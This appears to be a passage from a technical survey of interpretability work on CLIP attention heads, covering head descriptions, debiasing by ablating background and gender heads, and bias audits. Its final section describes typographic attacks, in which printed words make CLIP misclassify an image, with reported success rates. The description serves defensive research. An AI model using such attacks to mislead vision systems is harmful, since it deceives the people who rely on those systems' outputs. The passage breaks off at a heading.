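Gandelsman and colleagues built their pool of 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for general descriptions of images, then for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. They ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14, where the direct effects are concentrated.

One test of the descriptions replaces each head's contribution with its projection onto that head's descriptions, and replaces all the other terms in the final sum with their averages. With 60 descriptions per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Part of this small drop comes from the averaging, because averaging the MLP terms alone lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

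The result is less impressive than it may seem because each head outputs only 64 numbers, and its contributions therefore occupy about 64 of the 768 dimensions. Sixty distinct directions within that space will preserve most of the variation almost regardless of what they mean.

The team also tried replacing the generated sentences with the 3,498 most common English words or with 3,498 random vectors, using between 10 and 60 directions per head. The generated sentences gave higher accuracy at every number of directions, so they match the heads' useful directions better than common words or random vectors do. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences, made by asking ChatGPT for typical characteristics of each ImageNet class, gave even higher accuracy when each head had only a few descriptions. With 60 per head, the two sentence pools were about equal.

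### Heads with and without a clear role

For some heads, the top descriptions have an obvious theme. The table shows a selection from the top five of six heads in ViT-L-14.

| Head | Apparent role | Some of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" |
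| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An oval", "A sphere" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 22, head 9 | Unclear | "A photo of food", "Hands in an embrace", "Futuristic technology display" |
| Layer 21, head 3 | Unclear | "Precise timekeeping mechanism", "An image of Andorra", "thrilling sports challenge" |

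Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the unclear heads. A head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a coherent role only together.

### Explaining variance, having a role and deciding an image

TextSpan measures only how much of a head's variance its descriptions explain. A high value does not show that the head has a single role, which depends on whether the descriptions share a theme and whether they leave much out. Nor does it show that the head influenced a particular classification, which depends on the head's margin share for that image.

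In the small example, suppose the embedding of "waterbird" minus the embedding of "landbird" is (0, 0.3). The image with contribution (2, 0) fits the top description, "a beach", better than any other image, but its margin share, measured against the head's average, is 2 × 0 + 0 × 0.3 = 0. The image with contribution (0, 1) has a share of 0.3, although it is unrelated to "a beach". Most of what this head writes makes no difference to the choice between these two classes.

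When CLIP classifies a duck in front of a forest as a "landbird", a head labeled "location" is worth examining, but the label doesn't show that the head caused the mistake.

### The Concept Consistency Score

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, tried to measure how many heads have a single role. They collected the top five TextSpan descriptions for every head in the last four layers of six CLIP models. Then they labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest using those examples. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) used the same procedure.

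Three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet, judged whether each description fits its head's label. A head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of its descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three models accepted. One of the researchers also judged 100 descriptions and mostly agreed with the models, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

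The team tested whether consistent heads matter more by zeroing the attention weights of selected heads during the forward pass, so the results are total effects. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Model and training data | Heads scoring 5 | Heads scoring 0 or 1 | Intact accuracy | Without heads scoring 5 | Without heads scoring 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
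| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 65.08% | 56.07% | 62.39% |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 54.95% | 53.14% | 53.72% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 68.22% | 51.70% | 65.38% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 13 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 76.92% | 65.55% | 72.51% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 of 64 | 11 of 64 | 78.28% | 75.66% | 77.55% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 21 of 64 | 3 of 64 | 83.37% | 80.07% | 83.25% |

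Between a sixth and a third of the heads got the full score. Removing them always reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy more than removing the low-scoring heads, but there were also more of them to remove, seven times as many in the last model. Dividing each loss by the number of heads removed is a crude correction, since the effects of removing individual heads may not add up. After this correction, the difference is still clear in four of the models but almost disappears in the DataComp model, where accuracy falls by 0.16 points per high-scoring head and 0.15 per low-scoring head.

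Madasu and colleagues also removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, excluding the high scorers, and averaged the results over five draws. The random removals did less damage, but the team describes matching only the number of heads, not their layers. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, which lost the most accuracy, six of the ten high scorers are in the last layer, where removing a head tends to do the most damage. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the heads' layers rather than the consistency of their descriptions.

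There are exceptions on other datasets. For the LAION ViT-B-16 on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, removing the six low scorers lowered accuracy from 82.82% to 75.38%, while removing the 13 high scorers lowered it only to 78.91%. On Oxford Pets, removing either group raised the accuracy of the LAION ViT-L-14.

A more specific test gives better evidence that the labels are meaningful. Removing the high-scoring location heads of OpenAI's ViT-B-16 reduced accuracy on Country-211, a set of photographs sorted by country, from 22.81% to 14.09%. Removing heads with unrelated labels, such as animals, had little effect. If the location heads were just important for every task, removing heads with other labels should have reduced accuracy about as much.

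The score also depends on how broad the label is. Of the 21 high-scoring heads in the LAION ViT-L-14, two have the label "Descriptive", one "Descriptions" and one "Visual". These labels would fit almost any caption. For one of the "Descriptive" heads, head 5 of layer 21, the top descriptions in the 2023 lists have little in common. They include "Inquisitive facial expression", "A photograph of a big object" and "Burst of motion". The colour head and the counting head in the earlier table, however, did not get a full score. The share of heads with a full score is therefore a poor estimate of the share with one specific role.

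### The geometry of specialised heads

Even a consistent list of five descriptions may cover only part of a head's output. Basile and colleagues measured how each head's output varies over 80,000 ImageNet images. The first principal component, the direction along which the output varies most, accounts on average for about half of a head's variance in the first layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, but only about 10% in the last four. No other direction can explain more, so five text directions can explain at most about half of the variance in those last four layers, on average.

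The team also estimated how many dimensions the outputs occupy. In the last four layers, PCA needed 60 to 62 components to explain 99% of the variance. But TwoNN, which also works when the data lie on a curved surface, gave estimates of only 19 to 26.

Both results can be right, as a circle illustrates. A single angle locates a point on the circle, but describing the circle with straight directions takes two of them. Late heads similarly seem to vary in about 20 ways along a curved surface that bends through nearly all the dimensions available to them. TextSpan describes this surface with straight directions, so a short list of them can easily miss much of it.

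To test whether a head's role lies mainly in its first principal component, Basile and colleagues found five descriptions for that component alone and compared them with TextSpan's five for the whole head. Their agreement score is the number of standard deviations by which the similarity of the two lists differs from the average similarity between TextSpan's list and the whole pool of descriptions. The head for letters scored 4.93, and both of its lists contained only letters. A head for scenery scored 0.02. Of the 64 heads, 29 scored below 1, including the colour head at 0.58, so a head can have a recognisable role without one dominant direction.

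Another experiment tested whether a few heads are enough for a given task. The team scored each head by how well its output alone classified labelled examples, kept the best 5% of heads, and set everything else in the final sum to zero. The OpenCLIP model then averaged 73% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 70% for the intact model. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 54% to 85%. Randomly chosen heads averaged only 33%, but that is a weak baseline if the draws include early heads, which contribute little directly. The comparison with the intact model is better evidence that much of the information for a task is concentrated in a few heads. Those heads may also be useful for other tasks.

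Balasubramanian and colleagues argue against giving each component a fixed role, because one component may encode several features and one feature may require several components. They instead score every component for every feature, so a head can rank high for both colour and texture. The score is based on how closely the component's contribution correlates with the full image representation along the feature's text directions.

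Starting from a concept also makes it easier to test whether the chosen heads are specific to it. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applied a method closely related to TextSpan to generative models. It limited the pool to words for one concept and ranked heads by the share of variance those words explained. In the language model Mistral-7B, reversing the sign of the output of the top eight heads for country names harmed answers that were countries more than it harmed other answers. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer had no significant effect. The pruning experiments on CLIP lacked this layer-matched control.

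### The choice of descriptions and images

TextSpan can return only descriptions that are in its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues added more colours and letters to the pool because they had noticed those patterns, which also made it easier for heads to get five matching descriptions of colours or letters. TextSpan cannot describe a head as responding to gender if the pool has no words for gender, so a later audit of bias added demographic terms.

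The specific descriptions can also change from one run to another, so a head's theme, if it has one, is more reliable than the individual descriptions. Basile and colleagues ran TextSpan on the same model with the same pool and got the same five letters for the letter head as in 2023. For the location head, three of the five descriptions were the same, and the other two were also places. For head 8 of layer 20, only "Vibrant urban energy" appeared in both lists, and the second list included descriptions as unrelated as "Image taken in Norway" and "A skirt".

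The choice of images matters because TextSpan ranks descriptions by variance. The output of a head that responds to colour may vary little across black-and-white drawings, so colour descriptions would rank lower. Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with those on 13 other image datasets. The components of early heads were nearly the same on most datasets, while those of late heads generally differed more. The colour head's components differed especially strongly between ImageNet photographs and drawings of the same classes.

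Gentile and colleagues avoid this dependence by describing a head's weights instead of its outputs. They apply singular value decomposition to the head's value-output matrix, which splits it into 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads one direction from a token and writes the other to the residual stream, and a number gives the strength of the connection. They then describe each written direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large public database of everyday concepts.

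Choosing those concepts involves a trade-off between coherence and accuracy. The concepts most similar to a direction usually share a theme, but they miss much of what the direction contains. Choosing each new concept to reduce the remaining error reconstructs the direction better, but makes the list harder to interpret. Gentile and colleagues compromise by giving a bonus to concepts that resemble those already chosen. This trade-off is also a reason for caution about the Concept Consistency Score, because a coherent list may be incomplete.

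Some results closely match TextSpan's. For head 7 of layer 22, TextSpan's list is mostly about the seasons, and the strongest direction in the weights combines concepts such as "winterwear" and "winter buds". For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan's first description is "Image with a pair of subjects", and the strongest direction combines "two girls", "comedy duos" and other pairs. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the roles of at least some heads don't depend on the choice of images.

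Describing the weights still requires a pool of concepts, and the weights show only what a head can write, not how much of it the head writes for a given image.

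## Heads that carry background and demographic bias

If a head mainly responds to where a photograph was taken, removing it should make a bird classifier depend less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this in 2023 with heads they had labelled by reading TextSpan's descriptions. Later studies identified heads in other ways, such as from the model's mistakes, and also looked for gender and age bias.

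### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and the backgrounds come from the Places dataset. The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Half of the 5,794 test images show a bird on a background that conflicts with its class, such as a duck in a forest.

Overall accuracy can hide a dependence on the background, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. ViT-L-14 classifies 73.1% of all test images correctly but only 47.7% of the landbirds on water, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

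| Group (ViT-L-14) | Intact model | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |

### Removing the location heads

To get the last column, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the term in the final sum for every head they had labelled "geolocation" or "image location". Accuracy rose a lot for both groups with conflicting backgrounds and hardly changed for the other two.

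As a control, they also ablated ten randomly chosen heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five draws | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The location heads did better in all three models, even though taking the best of five draws favours the random heads. But removing random heads also helped, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the labels. In ViT-L-14, the best random set gained 10 points, compared with 25 for the location heads. In ViT-B-16, the best random set gained more than half as much as the location heads. Five draws are too few to tell how often random heads from the same layers would match a lead of five or six points.

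Random heads can help because worst-group accuracy measures more than dependence on the background. Any change that makes the model more inclined to answer "landbird" will improve its accuracy on landbirds on water, even if the background influences it as much as before. A more direct measure is the difference in accuracy between matching and conflicting backgrounds for the same class. The group results give these differences, in percentage points:

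| Model | Landbirds, before | Landbirds, after | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 50.5 | 36.8 | 22.6 | −1.1 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.1 | 22.0 | 26.9 | 14.3 |
| ViT-H-14 | 25.4 | 10.1 | 32.6 | 19.0 |

All six differences shrank, which is better evidence that the location heads carry background information. After the ablation, ViT-H-14 still recognised only 62.3% of waterbirds on water, so much of its remaining trouble with waterbirds is not due to a conflicting background. This explains its disappointing worst-group result. Its overall accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.1%, mainly because it classified more landbirds correctly.

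The choice of heads also depends on who reads the descriptions. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the procedure with their own labels, worst-group accuracy was 62.3% for ViT-B-16, 61.8% for ViT-L-14 and 58.7% for ViT-H-14. Their intact ViT-H-14 scored 50.3%, 13 points more than in the 2023 experiment, so the two studies differed in more than their labels. Each study's results are therefore comparable only with its own baselines.

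### Finding heads from the model's mistakes

Yeo and colleagues designed Locate-Then-Correct to avoid labelling heads by hand. It uses only images whose background conflicts with the class, and compares those the model gets wrong with those it gets right.

1. For each head, calculate the fraction of wrongly classified images on which it came first, meaning that it had the largest margin share. Call this fraction $W$, and call the same fraction for correctly classified images $R$.
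2. Call a head spurious if $W - R$ is above a threshold, and call it a class head if $R - W$ is above the same threshold.

The threshold is 1 divided by the number of heads that came first on at least one image. If only three heads did, the threshold is 0.33.

| Head | $W$ | $R$ | $W - R$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 | Spurious |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.40 | Class head |
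| S | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 | Neither |

This works only if the margin share is measured toward the class the model predicted, because on a misclassified image, the head that pushes hardest toward the correct class counteracts the error. The paper's general definition uses the predicted class, but its formula for this comparison uses the correct one, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

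The method then makes two corrections. It mean-ablates the spurious heads, and it strengthens the class heads with a step that Yeo and colleagues call knowledge injection. They ask GPT-4o to list visual differences between the classes and encode each pair of contrasting features as text. The difference between the two embeddings, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction $u$. Each class head's contribution $c$ then becomes:

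$$c \leftarrow c + \langle c, u \rangle \, u$$

This doubles the part of the contribution that lies along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The method repeats the step for each direction in turn. Both corrections are the same for every image, so classifying a new image doesn't require knowing its background.

### What the comparison assumes

Yeo and colleagues assume that on an image with a conflicting background, the background heads push the model toward the wrong class and the class heads push it toward the right one. The model misclassifies the image when the background heads outweigh the class heads, so background heads should rank first more often among misclassified images.

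The images must have conflicting backgrounds because the method can otherwise mistake spurious heads for class heads. When the paper tested the comparison on all the images, the method made this mistake in ViT-B-16 and strengthened the spurious heads, leaving worst-group accuracy at 15% instead of 73.3%. ViT-H-14 lost only two points, and in ViT-L-14 the method chose the same heads either way.

Restricting the images doesn't fully justify the assumption, because the background conflicts with the class in both groups. The model may have failed on some of these images because the bird was small, partly hidden or similar to birds of the other class. A head that encodes the bird's shape incorrectly would also rank first more often among the mistakes, and the method would label it spurious.

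The CounterAnimal dataset compares pictures of animals on usual and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) found that many of the errors come from unusual viewpoints, changes in the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar animals. Users of the dataset tend to attribute the whole drop in accuracy on the unusual pictures to the background.

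Locate-Then-Correct helped very little on CounterAnimal. Using the spurious heads found on Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the unusual images by 0.4 points in ViT-B-16, 0.2 in ViT-L-14 and 1.1 in ViT-H-14. The 0.2-point gain is about 12 of 5,926 images. Ablating hand-labelled location heads lowered accuracy in all three models. Many of the errors may have nothing to do with the background, in which case removing background heads can't correct them.

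It is also uncertain what the spurious heads encode, but Yeo and colleagues conclude that it is an association between background and bird class, rather than the background alone. To find heads that respond to the background, they had the model classify the background instead of the bird. In ViT-B-16, this identified head 6 of layer 11, whereas their main method had identified head 10 of layer 10. Ablating the heads found with the background task damaged background classification much more than ablating the spurious heads did.

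TextSpan's descriptions would not have revealed this difference. For head 10 of layer 10, they include "Tranquil boating on a lake" and "Secluded beach cove", which suggest an ordinary location head. In ViT-L-14, the top spurious head is head 14 of layer 23. Its descriptions include "Majestic soaring birds" and "An image with dogs" but no scenery, so someone using them to look for location heads would have missed it. The words that best match its output on Waterbirds cover both birds and habitats, including "beak", "gull", "bamboo" and "lake". This is consistent with the head associating birds with habitats, but a head that responds to each separately would produce the same list.

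### The need for labels

Locate-Then-Correct requires labels for both the background and the class of each image to select the conflicting images. Yeo and colleagues used a set of 4,795 labelled images, only 240 of which had conflicting backgrounds. They report that as little as 20% of the labels can be enough to find the best heads, though ViT-B-16 needed more labels than the larger models did.

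They also tried having CLIP predict the backgrounds. This version still needs class labels to identify which predictions were wrong. The table compares both versions with methods that need no training. Ortho-Cali changes the text embeddings so that captions differing only in the background get similar vectors. RoboShot uses a language model to list helpful and harmful concepts, then amplifies the helpful ones and removes the harmful ones in the whole image representation. All figures are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

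| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Hand-labelled location heads removed | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| RoboShot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Locate-Then-Correct, predicted backgrounds | 61.8% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| Locate-Then-Correct, true backgrounds | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |

Predicted backgrounds worked slightly better than true ones in the two larger models but 11.5 points worse in ViT-B-16. With true backgrounds, the lead over the best competing method was 5.2 points in ViT-B-16, 1.3 in ViT-L-14 and 10.6 in ViT-H-14. The paper's abstract claims a gain of more than 50% over methods that need no training, and *Locate then Correct*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the claim. The gain is that large in some comparisons, but not against the best competing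 method.

Training a small classifier on CLIP's image vectors can do better still. One method, JTT, gives extra weight to the examples that are hardest for the model to classify, and it reached 81.6% with ViT-L-14. Applying Locate-Then-Correct to the same classifier raised this to 89.6%.

All these methods need some information about the bias or the classes in advance. Wu and Cai (2025) argue in *SegDebias* that this limits the methods' use when the bias is unknown, and propose segmenting each image at test time instead.

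### Ablation contributes less than strengthening

The overall results don't show how much of the gain came from removing spurious heads, because the method also strengthens other heads. Yeo and colleagues tested the two corrections separately, again measuring worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Correction | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablation only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
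| Strengthening only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, applied to random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Strengthening did more than ablation in every model. In ViT-L-14, strengthening alone gained 28.4 points, and adding ablation gained another 1.7. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving more weight to information about the bird, so it is not evidence that the method correctly identified the heads responsible for the bias.

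The choice of which heads to strengthen matters. RoboShot's version of this step amplifies the same kind of features in the whole image representation. It lowered worst-group accuracy in ViT-B-16 and ViT-H-14 and raised it by less than a point in ViT-L-14. Applying both corrections to random heads seriously harmed performance.

But the random control combines the two corrections, so it can't show whether ablating the chosen heads is better than ablating random ones. The 2023 experiment allows a rough comparison. Its best random removal gained 6.7 points in ViT-B-16, 10.0 in ViT-L-14 and nothing in ViT-H-14, while targeted ablation here gained 12.8, 7.3 and 10.2 points. The ViT-L-14 gain is the least convincing, although it came from ablating one head, while each random removal involved ten.

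The strengthening step also depends on the language model's list of features. Across three lists, worst-group accuracy for ViT-H-14 averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the 71.3% in the table is above average. Accuracy for ViT-B-16 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

### Gender and occupation

Yeo and colleagues applied the same method to GenderBias-VL, a set of generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between images of men and images of women in the same occupation. They used 25 occupations to find the heads and the other 152 to test the result. The intact models were most biased on male-dominated occupations such as lawyer and chief executive.

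The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, for the ten most biased occupations.

| Correction | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Ablation only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Strengthening only | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both, applied to random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

Using random heads worked much better here than on Waterbirds. In all three models, applying both corrections to random heads reduced the difference more than targeted ablation alone did. In ViT-H-14, the full method was only six points better than the same method applied to random heads.

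One possible reason is that a difference in accuracy can shrink without any improvement. If a model recognises 90% of male lawyers and 20% of female ones, and a change lowers the first figure to 30%, the difference falls from 70 points to 10 while the model gets worse. The ten occupations also had the largest differences to begin with, so almost any disturbance would probably reduce them. Across all the test occupations, however, the random version had mixed results. It lowered the average difference from 16.3 to 12.2 points in ViT-B-16, left it almost unchanged in ViT-H-14 and raised it in ViT-L-14.

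Yeo and colleagues also tested ablation alone on real photographs. They ablated the gender heads they had found on the generated images and had CLIP search FairFace, a collection of labelled faces, for images matching captions such as "A photo of a evil person". They measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an equal number of men and women, with 0 meaning perfect balance. The imbalance fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B-16, from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L-14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H-14. The heads therefore also affect gender bias on other images and in another task, though the effect is small in the larger models.

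### An audit of 42 occupations

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* looked for attention heads associated with gender and age in an OpenCLIP ViT-L-14. It used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from FACET, a computer vision fairness benchmark. The model identified the occupation correctly in 64.3% of the photographs.

The intact model treated men and women very differently. It recognised 37.2% of male doctors but only 13.4% of female ones, and labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. To measure such differences, the audit made a table for each true occupation, with one row per gender and one column per predicted occupation. Cramér's $V$ shows how far the rows differ:

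$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \,(\min(G, K) - 1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{g,k} \frac{(O_{gk} - E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}}$$

$O_{gk}$ is the number of people in group $g$ whom the model assigned to occupation $k$, and $E_{gk}$ is the number expected if gender made no difference. $N$ is the number of people in the table, $G$ the number of groups and $K$ the number of predicted occupations. $V$ is 0 if the predictions are distributed identically for men and women, and 1 if the two groups never receive the same prediction. The difference between men and women was statistically significant in 19 of the 42 occupations, and $V$ averaged 0.381 over those 19.

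The audit used two methods to look for gender heads. The first compared each head's average contribution with text embeddings for occupations and demographic groups. The second ran TextSpan with an extended dictionary, which added 42 occupations and six demographic terms (male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older) to the original 3,497 descriptions. TextSpan chooses from the demographic terms and the ordinary visual descriptions together, so a head gets a demographic description only if the term explains a lot of the variance in the head's output.

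The first method selected four heads in the last three layers. The audit mean-ablated them in the final sum and compared the result with those from ablating ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

| Condition | Accuracy | Cramér's $V$ for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four selected heads ablated | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads ablated, average | 64.16% | 0.381 |

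The random sets' values of $V$ had a standard deviation of 0.002, so the selected heads clearly differ from a typical set. But the reduction is only about 5% of the original measured bias.

Most of the effect came from head 4 of layer 23. Ablating it alone reduced $V$ for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237, while ablating all four heads reduced it to 0.212. The effects of the four separate ablations sum to more than the joint effect, so the heads' effects overlap. Ablating only head 14 of layer 22, one of the selected heads, slightly increased the bias among doctors.

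Yeo and colleagues also found head 4 of layer 23 to be the main gender head in their ViT-L-14. They used generated images and the model's mistakes, while the audit used real photographs and alignment with text, so the agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The head's descriptions also fit, since they include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". But the same two descriptions top the list for head 2 of layer 21, and ablating that head reduced $V$ for doctors by only 0.044, so descriptions alone would not have shown which head matters more.

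### The choice of thresholds

The audit selected heads using two thresholds, one for how specifically a head aligns with a single demographic group and one for how well it aligns with the occupation. It tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds, ablated the heads each one selected, and kept the combination that gave the lowest $V$ without reducing accuracy. It then reported $V$ for that combination on the same images, which makes the procedure partly circular. The best of many combinations would probably lower $V$ somewhat even if the alignment scores contained no useful information.

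The audit acknowledges this risk but argues that the search chose only thresholds, while the alignment scores determined the heads. This only partly addresses the risk, because the thresholds also affect which heads pass. The random control helps more, although it compares the best set found by a search with random sets that were each drawn only once.

The random draws may also have missed the most important head. A set with one random head from layer 23 has a one in 16 chance of including head 4, assuming the draws could include it. All ten sets would then miss it about half the time, which would make the random results look more uniform than they are. The evidence that head 4 carries gender information is still good, because Yeo and colleagues found it independently. The evidence that the thresholds would pick the right heads in another model is weaker. A simple test would be to choose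 the thresholds on half of the photographs and measure $V$ on the other half.

### Age heads

The same procedure worked poorly for age. Only seven of the 42 occupations showed a significant age difference in the intact model, with an average $V$ of 0.224. Ablating the three selected heads lowered the average to 0.222, while ablating random heads raised it to 0.226.

The largest difference was among guards. The model recognised 89.3% of the young guards but only 44.8% of the older ones. Ablating the selected heads left accuracy on older guards unchanged and raised $V$ from 0.238 to 0.247. There were only 29 older guards, and one more correct prediction would have raised the model's accuracy on them by 3.4 points, so small changes in this group mean little.

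The audit does not settle whether age bias is spread over many heads or the alignment scores are a poor way to find the heads that carry it. The second possibility deserves attention because head 4 of layer 23 was also one of the three age heads. Ablating these three mostly reduced gender bias, lowering $V$ for gender by 0.015, almost as much as ablating the four gender heads did.

### Bias that moves elsewhere

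Ablating the gender heads raised the share of female doctors the model labelled as doctors from 13.4% to 29.6% and lowered the share it labelled as nurses from 78.2% to 55.3%. Among the 179 female doctors, that is 29 more "doctor" labels and 41 fewer "nurse" labels, so most of the change was toward the correct label.

But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the model now labelled more nurses as doctors. It had used gender as a clue, which was often right for female nurses. Of the 19 occupations with a significant gender difference, 11 improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. Some heads are both useful for classification and biased, a conflict that Madasu and colleagues also describe. The audit therefore recommends using ablation to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

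Ablating a head can also affect bias on another attribute. Ablating head 4 of layer 23 reduced gender bias but raised $V$ for age among guards from 0.238 to 0.252. *WRING Out The Bias* (2026) describes a similar problem with projection, a common debiasing method that removes a concept's direction from the whole image vector. Projection reduces the bias it targets but can strengthen others that nobody measured.

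Part of the difficulty is that mean-ablation removes all the information a head contributes about a particular image, including information unrelated to gender. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) instead replaces the output of demographic heads with a prototype for a demographic group, and also tests setting the output to zero. It reports that these interventions can significantly reduce gender and ethnicity bias in search and classification without lowering performance.

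Measurements of gender bias are also affected by other differences between the photographs. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that masking 10% of the objects in benchmark images changed the measured bias of a CLIP ViT-B-32 by 16.6% on average. For example, if the male doctors in a dataset hold stethoscopes more often than the female ones, a model that identifies doctors only by their stethoscopes will appear biased by gender. Ablating a gender head would not correct this error.

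### Ranking heads by editing the image

Another approach is to remove the background from an image and test which heads the model needs to detect the change. In *CIGMA*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) do this for generative vision-language models. They take images that the model classifies correctly and search each one for a region, 35% of the pixels, that preserves the prediction when a uniform colour covers everything else. They call this region the foreground.

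They measure the influence of the background on image $i$ by comparing the model's class probabilities for the full picture, $q_i$, with those for the picture without its background, $q_{i,-\mathrm{bg}}$:

$$B_i = \mathrm{JS}(q_i, \, q_{i,-\mathrm{bg}})$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. They then disable one head, run both pictures again to get $B_i^{(-h)}$, and score the head by how much the background's influence fell:

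$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( B_i - B_i^{(-h)} \big)$$

Finally, the method disables the 16 heads with the highest scores. Everything after a disabled head runs again, so the score includes indirect effects, which a margin share does not. The method needs no background labels or descriptions of heads, but it must run the model twice per image for every head.

*CIGMA* reports that accuracy rose by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points and background reliance fell by 79.5% to 88.1% across three small-image datasets and three models, including InternVL2-26B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing the location heads from CLIP raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds by 7 to 11 points, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

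The definition of the foreground is a weakness, because the search keeps whatever pixels the model needs for its prediction, whether or not they show the object. If a model recognises ducks by the water around them, the water may be counted as foreground, and the heads that respond to it would not count as background heads. Waterbirds would allow a stricter test, because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds and the true outline of each bird is known.

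## Heads that read written words in the image

CLIP can read words in an image, and the words can override what the image shows. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture that CLIP classifies as a goose when the word "Goose" is printed over it. Researchers call this a typographic attack. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues first described the problem in 2021, using handwritten labels stuck on objects. In a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, such attacks lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

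Unlike a backdoor, this failure doesn't require anyone to tamper with the model. Captions often repeat the words on a sign or a package, so reading those words helps the model match images to captions during training. As a result, the word "Goose" in an image moves the image representation toward "a photo of a goose", much as a real goose would.

When the model misclassifies an image with a misleading word written in it, it usually chooses that word. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) introduced RTA-100, a test set of 1,000 such images in 100 categories. Liu and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14 chose the object for 54.6% of these images and the written word for 39.0%, so the word accounted for about six in seven mistakes.

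### Where word information reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where this information appears. They used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each image. For every layer, they trained two linear probes (simple classifiers) on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word.

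The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and was over 99% accurate at the last layer in all five OpenCLIP models tested. Attention layers generally raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLPs tended to lower it. A probe can show that information is present but not that the prediction depends on it, so the team then altered individual heads.

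### Ranking heads by their attention to text

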